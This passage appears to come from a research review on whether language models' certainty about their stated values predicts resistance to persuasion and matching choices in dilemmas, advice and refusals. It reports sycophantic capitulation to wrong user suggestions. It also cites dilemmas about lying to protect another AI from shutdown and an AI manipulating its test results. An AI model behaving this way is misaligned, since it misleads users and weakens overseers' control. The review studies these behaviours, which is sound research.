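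The other reason applies at any temperature. In Huang's model of yes/no answers, some language models give nearly the same answer every time even when their preference is slight. If such a model leans slightly toward "no" on the comforting lie, and a new format shifts it toward "yes" by slightly more than that, it can go from nearly always answering "no" to nearly always answering "yes". Entropy is calculated for one prompt at a time, so it would be close to zero under both formats and would not show the switch.

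*Beyond Sycophancy* had models rate moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, then reworded some of the dilemmas twice. Qwen-3.7-Max gave its most likely rating a probability of almost 1, but that rating changed in 6 of 15 dilemmas. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an average probability of 0.98, it changed in 6 of 16. The changes were mostly small, and each model still ranked the dilemmas in nearly the same order. The models' leanings were therefore much more stable than the exact ratings to which they gave such high probabilities.

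### Arguments about moral dilemmas

The main experiment on argument in *Beyond Sycophancy* used 78 dilemmas with no correct answer. One copy of a model gave a rating, three other copies argued for positions the researchers had assigned them, and the first copy then gave a final rating. The researchers tested whether the probability of the initial rating predicted switching, after allowing for how many copies disagreed and how extreme the initial rating was.

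A higher probability went with less switching in four of seven models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Probability had no clear effect in GPT-5.4, Phi-4 or Qwen-3.7-Max. Qwen-3.7-Max's probabilities were nearly all close to 1, so they varied too little to predict much.

The extremity of the initial rating was often the better predictor of switching. In five of the seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, each further point between the initial rating and the middle of the scale cut the odds of switching by 57% to 76%. So a high-probability answer may persist because it is extreme, not because its probability is high, and psychologists treat extremity as separate from certainty. Extreme ratings are also further from the positions that opposing arguments support, and in the same experiments models usually gave less weight to arguments for distant positions.

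The results for probability are even weaker when the outcome is how much probability the initial rating lost. A rating that started 0.10 higher lost 0.099 more in GPT-4o and 0.098 more in GPT-5.4-mini, so almost none of the initial advantage survived the discussion, and the final probability barely depended on the initial one. In DeepSeek-V3.2, such a rating lost 0.073 more, so it kept more of its advantage.

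In a separate experiment with a single written argument, only DeepSeek-V3.2 moved clearly less toward the argument's position when its initial probability was higher.

### Pushback on questions with correct answers

Certainty predicts resistance more clearly on questions that have correct answers. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French questions. Answers changed from right to wrong most often when the two most likely answers had similar probabilities on the original question. This is expected, because a smaller shift in log-odds is enough to reverse the order of two such answers.

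Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how often models give in to a user at different levels of entropy. They used about 3,200 questions on medicine, economics and business, each with ten options. They ran each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and calculated the entropy of the answers. They then gave the model only four of the options, let it choose, and suggested a new option that was always wrong. The model had to keep its answer or switch. These are the average switch rates for seven models:

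| Questions | Entropy of zero | Entropy above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The results varied widely around these averages. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7.0% of cases with zero entropy and 77.2% of the others. For GPT-5.4 on diagnosis, the rates were only slightly different, at 16.6% and 18.1%. Zero entropy also did not guarantee resistance; Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, gave up 48.9% of the diagnoses on which all 100 of its earlier answers had agreed. Guo and colleagues call this "pure sycophancy", meaning the model gives in to the user without being uncertain.

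The experiment's design may explain part of the link with entropy. The entropy covered all ten options, but the model first chose from only four. If its earlier answers had been split among several options, one it often picked might have been left out of the four and then offered as the suggestion. Switching would then just mean choosing an option the model already favored. Consistent with this, models switched more often when the suggestion was a wrong answer they had often picked before.

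The results may also not carry over to value questions. The suggestion was always wrong, and a model that gives the same factual answer 100 times is more likely to be right, so it has probably learned something that contradicts the suggestion. A model that is unsure of a diagnosis also has good reason to defer to someone who may know better, and models did defer more when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of economists. If a model is divided over the comforting lie, another person's opinion gives it less reason to change its answer.

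### Stated confidence under persuasion

In one version of the experiment in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, Huang and colleagues had six models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer while receiving up to four persuasive messages. Answers with lower initial confidence changed earlier. For answers that eventually changed, confidence started at an average of 4.2 and usually fell over several rounds before the change. Answers that never changed kept high ratings.

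This is some evidence that stated confidence can predict whether an answer will change, but most of the questions were about facts or medicine. Huang and colleagues also kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered with a probability of at least 0.95. This removed 44% of the items on hateful language, the set closest to value questions, and the removed items were probably the most contested. It is therefore unclear how well stated confidence would predict changes on real dilemmas.

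A model's stated confidence doesn't always fall when it changes its answer under pressure. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which used spatial and physical questions, three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer. The model then reported about the same confidence in its new answer, so its confidence alone would not reveal the change.

Asking models to rate their confidence also changed how well they resisted persuasion. Average resistance was lower than in the same conversations without ratings for 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. Under the standard persuasive messages, Qwen 2.5-7B's score on hateful language dropped from 61.1% to 4.9%. But Mistral 7B's score on medical questions rose from 4.7% to 28.1%. The score counts every answer as resistant unless it changed from right to wrong, including answers that were wrong from the start. Asking for a rating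 could therefore raise the score just by making more first answers wrong.

Huang and colleagues contrast the overall decline with the finding by Petrocelli and colleagues that repeatedly expressing an attitude makes people clearer about it, which helps them resist persuasion. The comparison is loose, because rating an answer is different from repeating it. Results on ratings are also mixed, since Pawitan and Holmes found that GPT-4o kept more of its answers when it had just reported its confidence.

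Showing a model its own earlier answer is a closer counterpart to repetition. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that this made a model more confident in the answer and less likely to change it, even when given opposing advice. This superficially resembles the human effect.

The resemblance may be superficial, because a model can defend an answer it never gave. In another experiment in *Beyond Sycophancy*, researchers told models that they had previously given a dilemma a rating they hadn't actually favored. GPT-4o then preferred the false rating to its real one in 91% of cases. The rate was 44% when the prompt attributed the rating to the user and 17% when it attributed it to another AI. For GPT-5.4, the three rates were 13%, 11% and 8%. So in at least some older models, presenting a rating as the model's own previous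 answer produced much of the effect that one might otherwise attribute to a strengthened attitude.

### Training that made verdicts steadier but not firmer

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides evidence that low variation does not amount to firmness, because training that reduced one kind of variation did not also make a model harder to sway. In the study, a small Gemma 4 model argued 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each from the standpoint of five ethical theories. For every prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and judged them in pairs, and training rewarded the arguments that won.

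They then tested the model on dilemmas it hadn't seen:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, in both tellings | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the order of the options changed less than half as many verdicts, and the model gave much more direct advice. But it sided with the narrator about as often as before and accepted the user's framing slightly more often. A larger model that scored the same replies also found an increase in accepted framings, of 4.3 percentage points.

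Four carefully chosen worked examples in the prompt made the original model more consistent without additional training. With these examples, swapping the options changed only 2.1% of its verdicts, and the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

Log-odds help explain how a model can become steadier without becoming firmer. In an earlier example, a model favored telling the grieving daughter the truth by 0.90, but it also favored whichever option came first by 1.30, so the order of the options could change its answer. If training doubled the preference for the truth to 1.80, the model would choose the truth in either order. The probability of that answer would also rise, and the answer entropy would fall.

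A user's framing, however, can change which answer the model prefers. Suppose the daughter's brother writes, "My sister couldn't cope with the truth, so how should I word the lie?" A model might help him every time, even if he reorders his sentences, without questioning his premise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the premise that takes the least effort to find, which is the one in the prompt.

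The researchers tested one small model, with one training run for each version, and measured changes under reordering rather than answer entropy. Their experiment still shows that one common kind of variation can fall by half while a model stays just as easy to lead. Low entropy or a stable answer under reordering is therefore evidence that a model resists irrelevant changes in the prompt, but researchers need to test separately whether it resists a user's premises or arguments.

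A model with firm values can have good reason to change its verdict. If a narrator adds that they have reacted badly before, for example, the model might reasonably blame them more. Tests of firmness should therefore separate edits that add a relevant fact from those that add only pressure.

### Ambiguous dilemmas as a rival explanation

Even a strong correlation between entropy and flips wouldn't show that certainty makes an answer resistant, because the dilemma itself could produce both, without a separate inner state of certainty. When a dilemma has good reasons on both sides, a model may answer differently from run to run, and a slight rewording may change its answer.

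Some of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results fit this explanation. Verdicts that no one was at fault, which are common in borderline cases, flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other person. In one such case, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post instead ended with the man insisting he had done nothing wrong, three models switched to blaming him.

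Different models also seem to have difficulty with the same dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the written reasoning of three further models, which rechecked or reconsidered their conclusions in 45.8% of cases. When one model did this on a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time. Verdicts agreed across the three answer formats 37.9% of the time when rechecking occurred under all three, compared with 76.2% when it never occurred. This pattern is easier to explain by the dilemmas than by each model's own degree of certainty.

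A developer can use entropy to predict which verdicts are likely to change without knowing why the two are linked, as long as it predicts changes beyond those expected from sampling noise. But anyone claiming that the model holds to a value because it is certain has to rule out ambiguity as the explanation for that link.

A first step is to compare how well GPT-4.1's own entropy and DeepSeek's entropy predict GPT-4.1's flips. The score would mostly be measuring something about the dilemma if both predicted equally well, but would have to reflect something about GPT-4.1 if its own entropy predicted better. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva have the data to test this, since all four models judged the same posts.

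A stronger test would change certainty while keeping the dilemma the same. Fazio and Zanna did this with people, and Kumaran and colleagues came close with a model when they lowered its reported confidence in an unchanged trivia answer. Researchers could lower a model's reported confidence in its answer to a value question, then argue against that answer. If the same arguments changed the answer no more often than when the model's confidence was left alone, that would be good evidence that reported confidence plays no part in whether it resists argument.

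## Whether high-certainty values predict choices in concrete dilemmas

We would expect an attitude held with certainty to guide action as well as resist argument. Attitudes that people hold confidently seem to guide their actions, so a model's choices should match its stated values more often when it is more certain of them. Several groups have compared what models endorse with what they choose, but they mostly report an overall score for each model, which doesn't show whether the matches are concentrated among the answers the model was most certain of.

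### How to run the test

A researcher would need several hundred pairs, each consisting of a value question and a scenario involving the same value. One question might ask whether it is wrong to tell a bereaved person a comforting lie. Its scenario would present a message from a bereaved daughter and two draft replies, one truthful and one not. The scenario shouldn't add a consideration that the question leaves out. If the daughter also writes that she never wants to know the truth, a model could withhold it without contradicting its general view.

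The researcher would measure certainty for each question separately and present the scenario in a fresh conversation. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) warn in *Alignment Revisited* that a model that has just stated a principle often stays consistent with it later in the same chat. The researcher would also need to vary the order of the options independently in the question and the scenario. Otherwise, a model that always answers "A" could give matching answers every time without having any values.

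A model can seem to contradict its own reasoning when a program misreads its conclusion. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), 26.4% and 22.0% of the conclusions that a program extracted from two models' written reasoning seemed to contradict the models' actions. When the models marked their decision with an explicit tag, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The reasoning often mentioned several possible actions, and the program had picked out the wrong one.

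With these data, the researcher can fit a regression:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{match}_i)}{1-P(\text{match}_i)} = \alpha + \beta c_i + \gamma x_i$$

The variable $c_i$ is the log-odds of the model's preferred answer to question $i$, and a match means the model's choice in the scenario agrees with that answer. The variable $x_i$ stands for anything else that might affect matching, such as how extreme the model's position is. If $\beta$ is positive, answers with higher certainty match more often.

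A positive $\beta$ could still come from the questions rather than from the particular model. In *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), models saw the exact test questions from nine evaluations and predicted their own behaviour. These predictions correlated with the models' real behaviour at 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it about as strongly (0.28). As with flipped verdicts, a researcher should therefore check whether another model's certainty predicts the choices just as well.

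### The matching baseline

Suppose a model picks one side of a value question with probability $p$ and the same side of the matching scenario with probability $q$. If the two answers are independent draws, they match when both land on that side or both land on the other:

$$P(\text{match}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If a model choosing between two options gives one of them the same probability $p$ in the scenario as in the question, its two sampled answers match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.52 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.905 at $p = 0.95$. A researcher who counted matches would see them rise steeply with certainty, but only because the model has the same leaning in both places and slight leanings produce inconsistent samples.

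Matches can rise with certainty even when scenario choices are unrelated to certainty. In the last column of this table, the model picks its preferred side in 80% of scenarios, whatever the question:

| Probability of the stated answer | Match rate if the scenario has the same probability | Match rate if every scenario has a probability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
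| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The last column rises from 0.56 to 0.79 only because the stated answer is noisy. When the model's preferred answer has a probability of 0.60, four in ten single replies give the other answer, and a scenario choice that follows the model's real preference then counts as a mismatch.

The remedy is to compare each scenario choice with the model's preferred answer, as the regression does, instead of with a single reply. The match rate in the last column is then 0.80 at every level of certainty, and $\beta$ is 0. In the middle column, the match rate equals $p$, so $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1. A $\beta$ between 0 and 1 would suggest that the model's leanings carry over to scenarios, but more weakly. This method requires a good estimate of the preferred answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.60, the majority of ten replies is wrong 17% of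 the time, and the replies are tied another 20% of the time.

Even a $\beta$ of 1 would show only that leanings carry over, not that certainty makes a model act on a leaning more reliably than the leaning's strength would predict. Token probability can't test this by itself, because the same number would measure both the leaning and the certainty. Adding stated confidence to the regression would help, because it would show whether confidence predicts matches among answers with the same log-odds.

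### Why answers above 0.95 reveal little

The test also needs questions that the model answers with different degrees of certainty. Carro and colleagues found almost no variation in four models' repeated answers to the subjective questions kept in the study. If nearly every stated answer has a probability above 0.95, the baseline for those answers ranges only from 0.905 to 1, and few uncertain answers are left to compare with the certain ones.

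Suppose answers with a probability near 0.60 match the model's choice in the scenario 60% of the time, and answers near 0.97 match it 75% of the time. With 1,225 pairs split evenly between the two groups, the 95% margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 5 points. If only 40 of the pairs are in the 0.60 group, the margin is about 15 points, and a researcher could easily miss the difference.

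Repeated answers are especially uninformative when the probability is near 1, since it takes 59 identical replies to rule out a probability below 0.95. Log-odds distinguish high probabilities better (0.95 corresponds to 2.94 and 0.999 to 6.91), but preference training may have created much of that difference. It is more reliable to include questions on which the model's answers are split, drawn from the same topics as the ones it answers with near certainty.

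### Sixteen values in 3,000 dilemmas

The most relevant experiment uses dilemmas from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with 1,040 short questions about risky behaviour, such as whether a model would lie about another AI's intentions so that it isn't shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten detailed dilemmas, and the researchers randomly chose 3,000 of them. In one, an AI that has developed breakthrough treatments has also been manipulating its test results. Exposing the manipulation would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

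Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled the values behind each action, using 16 categories such as truthfulness, privacy and care. People who checked 150 of the dilemmas gave the labels an average of 4.25 out of 5 for how well the value supported the action. Chiu and colleagues counted a win for each value behind the action a model chose and a loss for each value behind the other action. They converted these results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and then ranked the values from 1 to 16.

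To measure stated values, the researchers asked the models which of two values mattered more, using every ordered pair of the 16 values in five wordings, for 1,200 questions. The correlation between these stated ranks and the ranks implied by the models' choices in the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas.

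Neither correlation rules out a weak positive relationship, because with only 16 values a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero. Most dilemmas also involve several values at once, so privacy could rank first partly because it tends to support actions that the models choose for other reasons.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models, with and without the option of a neutral answer. In the forced version, a model had to pick one of two values or actions. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended. The researchers excluded these neutral answers when calculating the ranks.

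| Value questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between stated and enacted ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

On the value questions, the models chose neutral options 48.2% to 100% of the time. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still chose an action, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral 3 models gave neutral answers almost every time. Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" in about 70% of cases.

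More capable models also had higher correlations between stated and enacted ranks, but only when the value questions allowed neutral answers and the dilemmas did not. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the rank correlation between capability and consistency was 0.58 in that condition, −0.2 when neither part allowed neutral answers, and −0.04 when both did. The 0.58 is suggestive at best, since an ordinary correlation on the same data was 0.42 and not statistically significant.

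Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking and told it to follow the higher-ranked value whenever two conflicted. A few small models became more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models tested. This is some evidence that the gap isn't only due to models failing to recall their stated priorities.

### What the neutral answers remove

We would expect the jump from 0.2 to 0.7 if the values a model is more certain about guided its choices better. A model with no preference between creativity and adaptability still has to name one in a forced choice, and it may just name the first. Removing such comparisons should leave a ranking based on stronger preferences. Mahajan and colleagues interpret the result this way, and they are probably partly right.

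But a model can give a neutral answer and still have a strong preference. For example, it might be trained to say "it depends" whenever someone asks it to rank two good things, yet pick honesty over kindness 99% of the time when forced to choose. The filter would then remove one of the model's most certain preferences. Mahajan and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and recorded neither token probabilities nor answer entropy, so they couldn't check how often this happened.

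Dropping neutral answers can also distort the ranking. The stated ranks depend on how often each value wins among the remaining answers, and each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 questions. If a model gives no neutral answers to the questions about truthfulness and picks it in 120 of the 150, truthfulness has a win rate of 80%. If the model answers neutrally in 145 of the questions about care and picks care in the other five, care has a win rate of 100% and ranks higher. A model that is neutral 98% of the time leaves only 24 answers, in which each value appears three times on average.

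The wording may also have contributed. Mahajan and colleagues say they reproduced the original protocol for the forced condition, with questions such as "Which is more important to uphold?" The expanded questions ask which value should take priority when the two are in tension. That is closer to what the dilemmas ask, so this wording could raise the correlation even without a neutral option.

The condition that allowed neutral answers to both the value questions and the dilemmas fits the certainty hypothesis less well. If removing uncertain answers were enough to reveal a model's values, removing them from the dilemmas should also have raised the correlations, but they collapsed. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of choices that remained. That is plausible for the models that were nearly always neutral, since a neutral rate of 99% leaves 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas. It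 would be a weaker explanation for the Llama models, which kept most of their choices.

A fairly simple experiment could separate certainty from neutrality. A researcher would force an open model, such as Llama-3.1-405B, to answer every value question, and would record the token probability of each answer. They would then recalculate the ranks three times: without the least certain half of the answers, without a random half, and without the questions on which the model had chosen a neutral option. If dropping the least certain answers raised the correlation well above what random dropping produced, the result would directly support the certainty hypothesis.

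Even that would be evidence about rankings rather than individual choices. A model could rank truthfulness first both times and still lie in a particular dilemma. Correlations over 16 values are also imprecise. The 95% interval is very roughly −0.3 to 0.6 for a correlation of 0.2, and 0.3 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.7. The increase is more convincing because it appeared across many models.

### How large the general gap is

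Two other frameworks measure how often models depart from their stated values, though neither tests whether they do so less often when they are certain. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduced ValueActionLens, which covers 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. It includes 14,784 GPT-written actions, one for and one against each value in each setting. A model rates its agreement with a value in a given setting, then separately chooses between the two actions.

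The main score is F1, which here depends on how well the two tasks agree about the values a model rejects. Averages ranged from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect. These scores exaggerate the gap between statement and action, which directly conflicted in only 14.3% to 19.2% of cases. The scores are low largely because models agreed with most values, and F1 doesn't count cases where a model endorses a value and then acts on it.

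The conflict rates can also look too reassuring, because a model that endorses nearly everything and nearly always picks the endorsing action will often match itself by chance. The published figures imply that chance alone would produce matches in roughly 78% of cases for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 71% for GPT-4o-mini, compared with observed rates of 81% and 85%. GPT-4o-mini's statements therefore predicted its choices clearly better than chance, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's only slightly better.

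Shen and colleagues didn't record certainty. They averaged each response over eight versions of the prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and found less than 5% variation when they repeated a subset ten times. The spread across the eight versions could serve as a rough measure of certainty, and someone could use their released data to test whether it predicts the conflicts.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) studied how models give advice rather than how they choose actions. Its framework, VALDI, has 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance. The model first says whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten broad values. It then writes the advice, and two GPT models identify which values the advice promotes. F1 scores for the match between the stated and promoted values, averaged over the three labels, were between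 0.44 and 0.48 for four models, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Having the model reason first lowered the score for three of the models and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

Some of the gap comes from how VALDI scores advice. It counts a value as neutral if the advice doesn't mention it, so a short reply to the grieving daughter could be counted as failing to enact tradition or achievement because it left them out. The automatic labels also agreed only moderately well with human ones (0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

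One result from Rakshit and colleagues seems to bear on certainty. Models often endorsed benevolence and self-direction, but the advice scored near the random baseline on both. The researchers take this as evidence that strength of endorsement doesn't drive alignment. They measured strength by how often GPT-4o endorsed a value across scenarios, not by how certain it was in any one of them.

The scoring method alone could also produce this result. Suppose a model always says that benevolence should be encouraged, and its advice encourages it 80% of the time and is neutral otherwise. Its F1 score would be 0.89 for "encourage" and zero for the other two labels. The average, 0.30, is no better than chance, even though the advice usually matches the stated value. Like the dilemma experiments by Mahajan and colleagues, VALDI used a temperature of 0 and recorded no probabilities or repeated answers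 that could be used to estimate certainty.

### The studies that come closest

No study appears to have tested, question by question, whether token probability, answer entropy or stated confidence predicts what a model chooses in a matching scenario. Two studies have collected most of the data needed for such a test.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, wrote 1,225 pairs, each made up of a question and a matching scenario. In one pair, the question is whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, and in the scenario a summer camp counsellor chooses between a competitive obstacle course and a team challenge. Each pair tests a single principle, whereas the 3,000 dilemmas mix several values. About 8% of the pairs test economics and have correct answers.

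Across 12 models, answers matched in 49% to 76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 84% on ethical values but 67% on other values, such as making one's parents proud. For the ten open models, Xu and colleagues also compared the first-token probabilities for the question and the scenario, using a similarity score that is 1 when they are identical. Five of these were base models, which they compared with their post-trained versions:

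| Model | Matches, base | Matches, post-trained | Similarity, base | Similarity, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 73% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 64% | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 66% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 65% | 54% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 49% | 0.96 | 0.56 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the inconsistency worse. Similarity scores fell for all five models, but the match rate rose for three. Similarity tends to fall when probabilities become more extreme. If a base model gives one side a probability of 0.55 in the question and 0.45 in the scenario, the similarity is 0.99 even though its preferred answers conflict. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the similarity is 0.29.

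The table is more useful as indirect evidence about certainty. Xu and colleagues attribute the base models' frequent mismatches to a lack of strong beliefs. If that were the main problem, the sharper probabilities after post-training should have produced many more matches. The largest gain was 6 percentage points, and two models got worse. This is consistent with the idea that post-training often makes a model more certain of its answers without making its choices follow them. However, the table compares whole models, so it can't show which answers became more certain.

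They then trained models to reverse their answers to either the value questions or the scenarios. The trained answers changed far more than the matching untrained ones, many of which moved in the wrong direction. A developer could therefore train a model to state a value almost every time without getting it to make choices that match.

The pairs and the open models are publicly available, so anyone could run the regression with log-odds from the value questions. But the models are old, and newer ones might behave differently.

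Gu and colleagues put 23 general questions, each in 11 wordings, to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They treated the share of each answer as the model's stated probability, then measured how often the model chose the same side in related scenarios. The average difference between the two shares was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. They excluded Claude because it gave neutral answers to the general questions 84% of the time.

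Sampling noise could explain much of those differences, because each question had only about five scenarios. Even if a model had a fixed probability of 0.80 everywhere, samples of 11 and 5 would differ by about 0.17 on average.

Many scenarios also deliberately change something relevant. GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one life to save five but declined to swerve a car into two people to save five, and these answers don't contradict each other. Some of the general questions, such as whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, are not about the model's values.

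The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to all 11 wordings of one question about reciprocity, then chose the other side in two thirds of the scenarios. Gemini's figures imply the same pattern on a different question. A model's unanimous answers can therefore be poor predictors of its choices, but 23 questions are too few to tell whether they fail less often than divided answers.

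Questions of fact provide better evidence that such a link is possible. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was diagnosing chronic kidney disease. They used 16 prompts for each case. In the kidney disease cases, some prompts asked how likely the disease was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. The researchers assumed that all 16 responses depended on a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief, which they estimated from one kind of response and used to predict the other.

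For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where chance is 50%. Weaker models did much worse, which suggests that the value studies, which used older models, may understate how well certainty predicts choices. But the likelihood of kidney disease is an obvious reason to test for it, and the prompts often told the model how likely the disease had to be before it should act. There is no similar rule for how a model that is 70% confident that a lie is wrong should reply to the daughter.

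The method would still suit value questions. A researcher could estimate a model's leaning from several wordings of each question, then use that estimate to predict its choice in the scenario. Using several wordings would make the estimate less noisy than a single token probability. Adding stated confidence as a second predictor would test whether it improves on predictions from the leaning alone.

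## Whether stated preferences predict advice, effort and other conduct

In the studies of values and dilemmas, a model still picks one of two sides, much as it does when answering a value question. Most of what models do for users is different, such as giving advice, declining requests, and writing essays of varying quality. A model that is certain one outcome is better than another might act on that certainty in all these ways, or only when asked to choose.

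In most research on this question, a model makes many choices between outcomes, and researchers use those choices to estimate how strongly it prefers each outcome. Preference strength is related to certainty about an answer, but they aren't the same.

### From repeated choices to preference strength

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a utility that varies from one choice to the next. The utility of outcome $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins. The probability that $x$ beats $y$ is then

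$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers. Software finds the means and variances that best fit the observed choices.

Suppose a language model compares three charities with mean utilities of 2, 1.5 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, so that the difference in utility between any two has a standard deviation of 1. The model picks the top charity over the middle one 69% of the time (an entropy of 0.89 bits) and over the bottom one 98% of the time (0.16 bits). A model can therefore have a strong preference for an outcome, judged against all the others, and still be uncertain in a single answer that compares it with the next best one.

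The variance is closer to a measure of uncertainty about the outcome itself. If the top charity had the same mean but a variance of 3.5, the model would choose it over the bottom one only 84% of the time. The scale of the utilities is arbitrary, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes none of the probabilities. A utility of 2 in one model therefore isn't necessarily a stronger preference than a utility of 1 in another.

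Elo ratings are a simpler alternative. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 72 entities and calculated

$$\text{rating} = 1500 + 32 \times (\text{actual wins} - \text{expected wins})$$

In chess, a player's expected wins depend on the players' current ratings. Slama and colleagues started every entity at 1500 and updated the ratings only once, so every entity was expected to beat half of its 71 opponents, or 35.5. An entity that beats all 71 ends up with a rating of 2636. These ratings are win counts on a different scale, so they rank the entities well but don't show whether an entity won narrowly or by a wide margin.

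Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the counts, so a model that always picked the first option would seem indifferent about everything. Some of the increase in decisiveness may therefore come from larger models being less influenced by the order of the options, rather than from firmer preferences. Decisive and consistent choices also don't show that a model acts on its preferences in other situations.

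### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with five unnamed models from two providers. They used 72 entities that a user might donate to, but don't disclose what kind of entities these were. For each of the 2,556 possible pairs, they asked five times which entity had the more positive impact on the world, alternating the order of the two. They used a temperature of 1 and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

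The researchers measured several kinds of conduct in separate conversations. The table shows the range, across the five models, of Spearman correlations between conduct and the preference ratings. A positive correlation means that conduct favoured the preferred entities.

| Conduct | Correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities should get $1,000 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
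| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give donation advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when the prize goes to the entity | −0.24 to 0.64 |

The correlations between stated preferences and advice are about as high as they could be. When Slama and colleagues had the models rank 36 of the entities in a single list, the result correlated with the pairwise ratings at 0.91 to 0.92. Changing the format of the preference question therefore affected the ranking at least as much as asking for advice instead.

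But the advice question was very similar to the preference question. A sensible adviser recommends the charity that does the most good, so a model that estimated impact but had no preferences would produce the same correlation. The prompt for dividing $100,000 included an instruction to give more to the more useful entities. These results show that models apply a judgment consistently across separate conversations, which is a fairly weak form of acting on a value.

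Refusals are less directly related to the original question. Dropping them can bias the remaining answers, but Slama and colleagues used them as data. They repeated each request until the model named one of the two entities, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts for entities they preferred less. When both entities in a pair had low ratings, the number of attempts rose by more than the two separate effects would predict.

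The models may have refused because developers train them to stay out of controversies, rather than because of their preferences. A model might both rate controversial entities lower and refuse to discuss them. The reasons the models gave fit this explanation. The three models from one provider appealed to neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals for the least preferred quarter of entities, but in only 1% to 2% for the most preferred quarter. When they refused for the most preferred quarter, they nearly always said that the choice was a personal decision. Outsiders don't know what the entities were, so they can't check how controversial they were.

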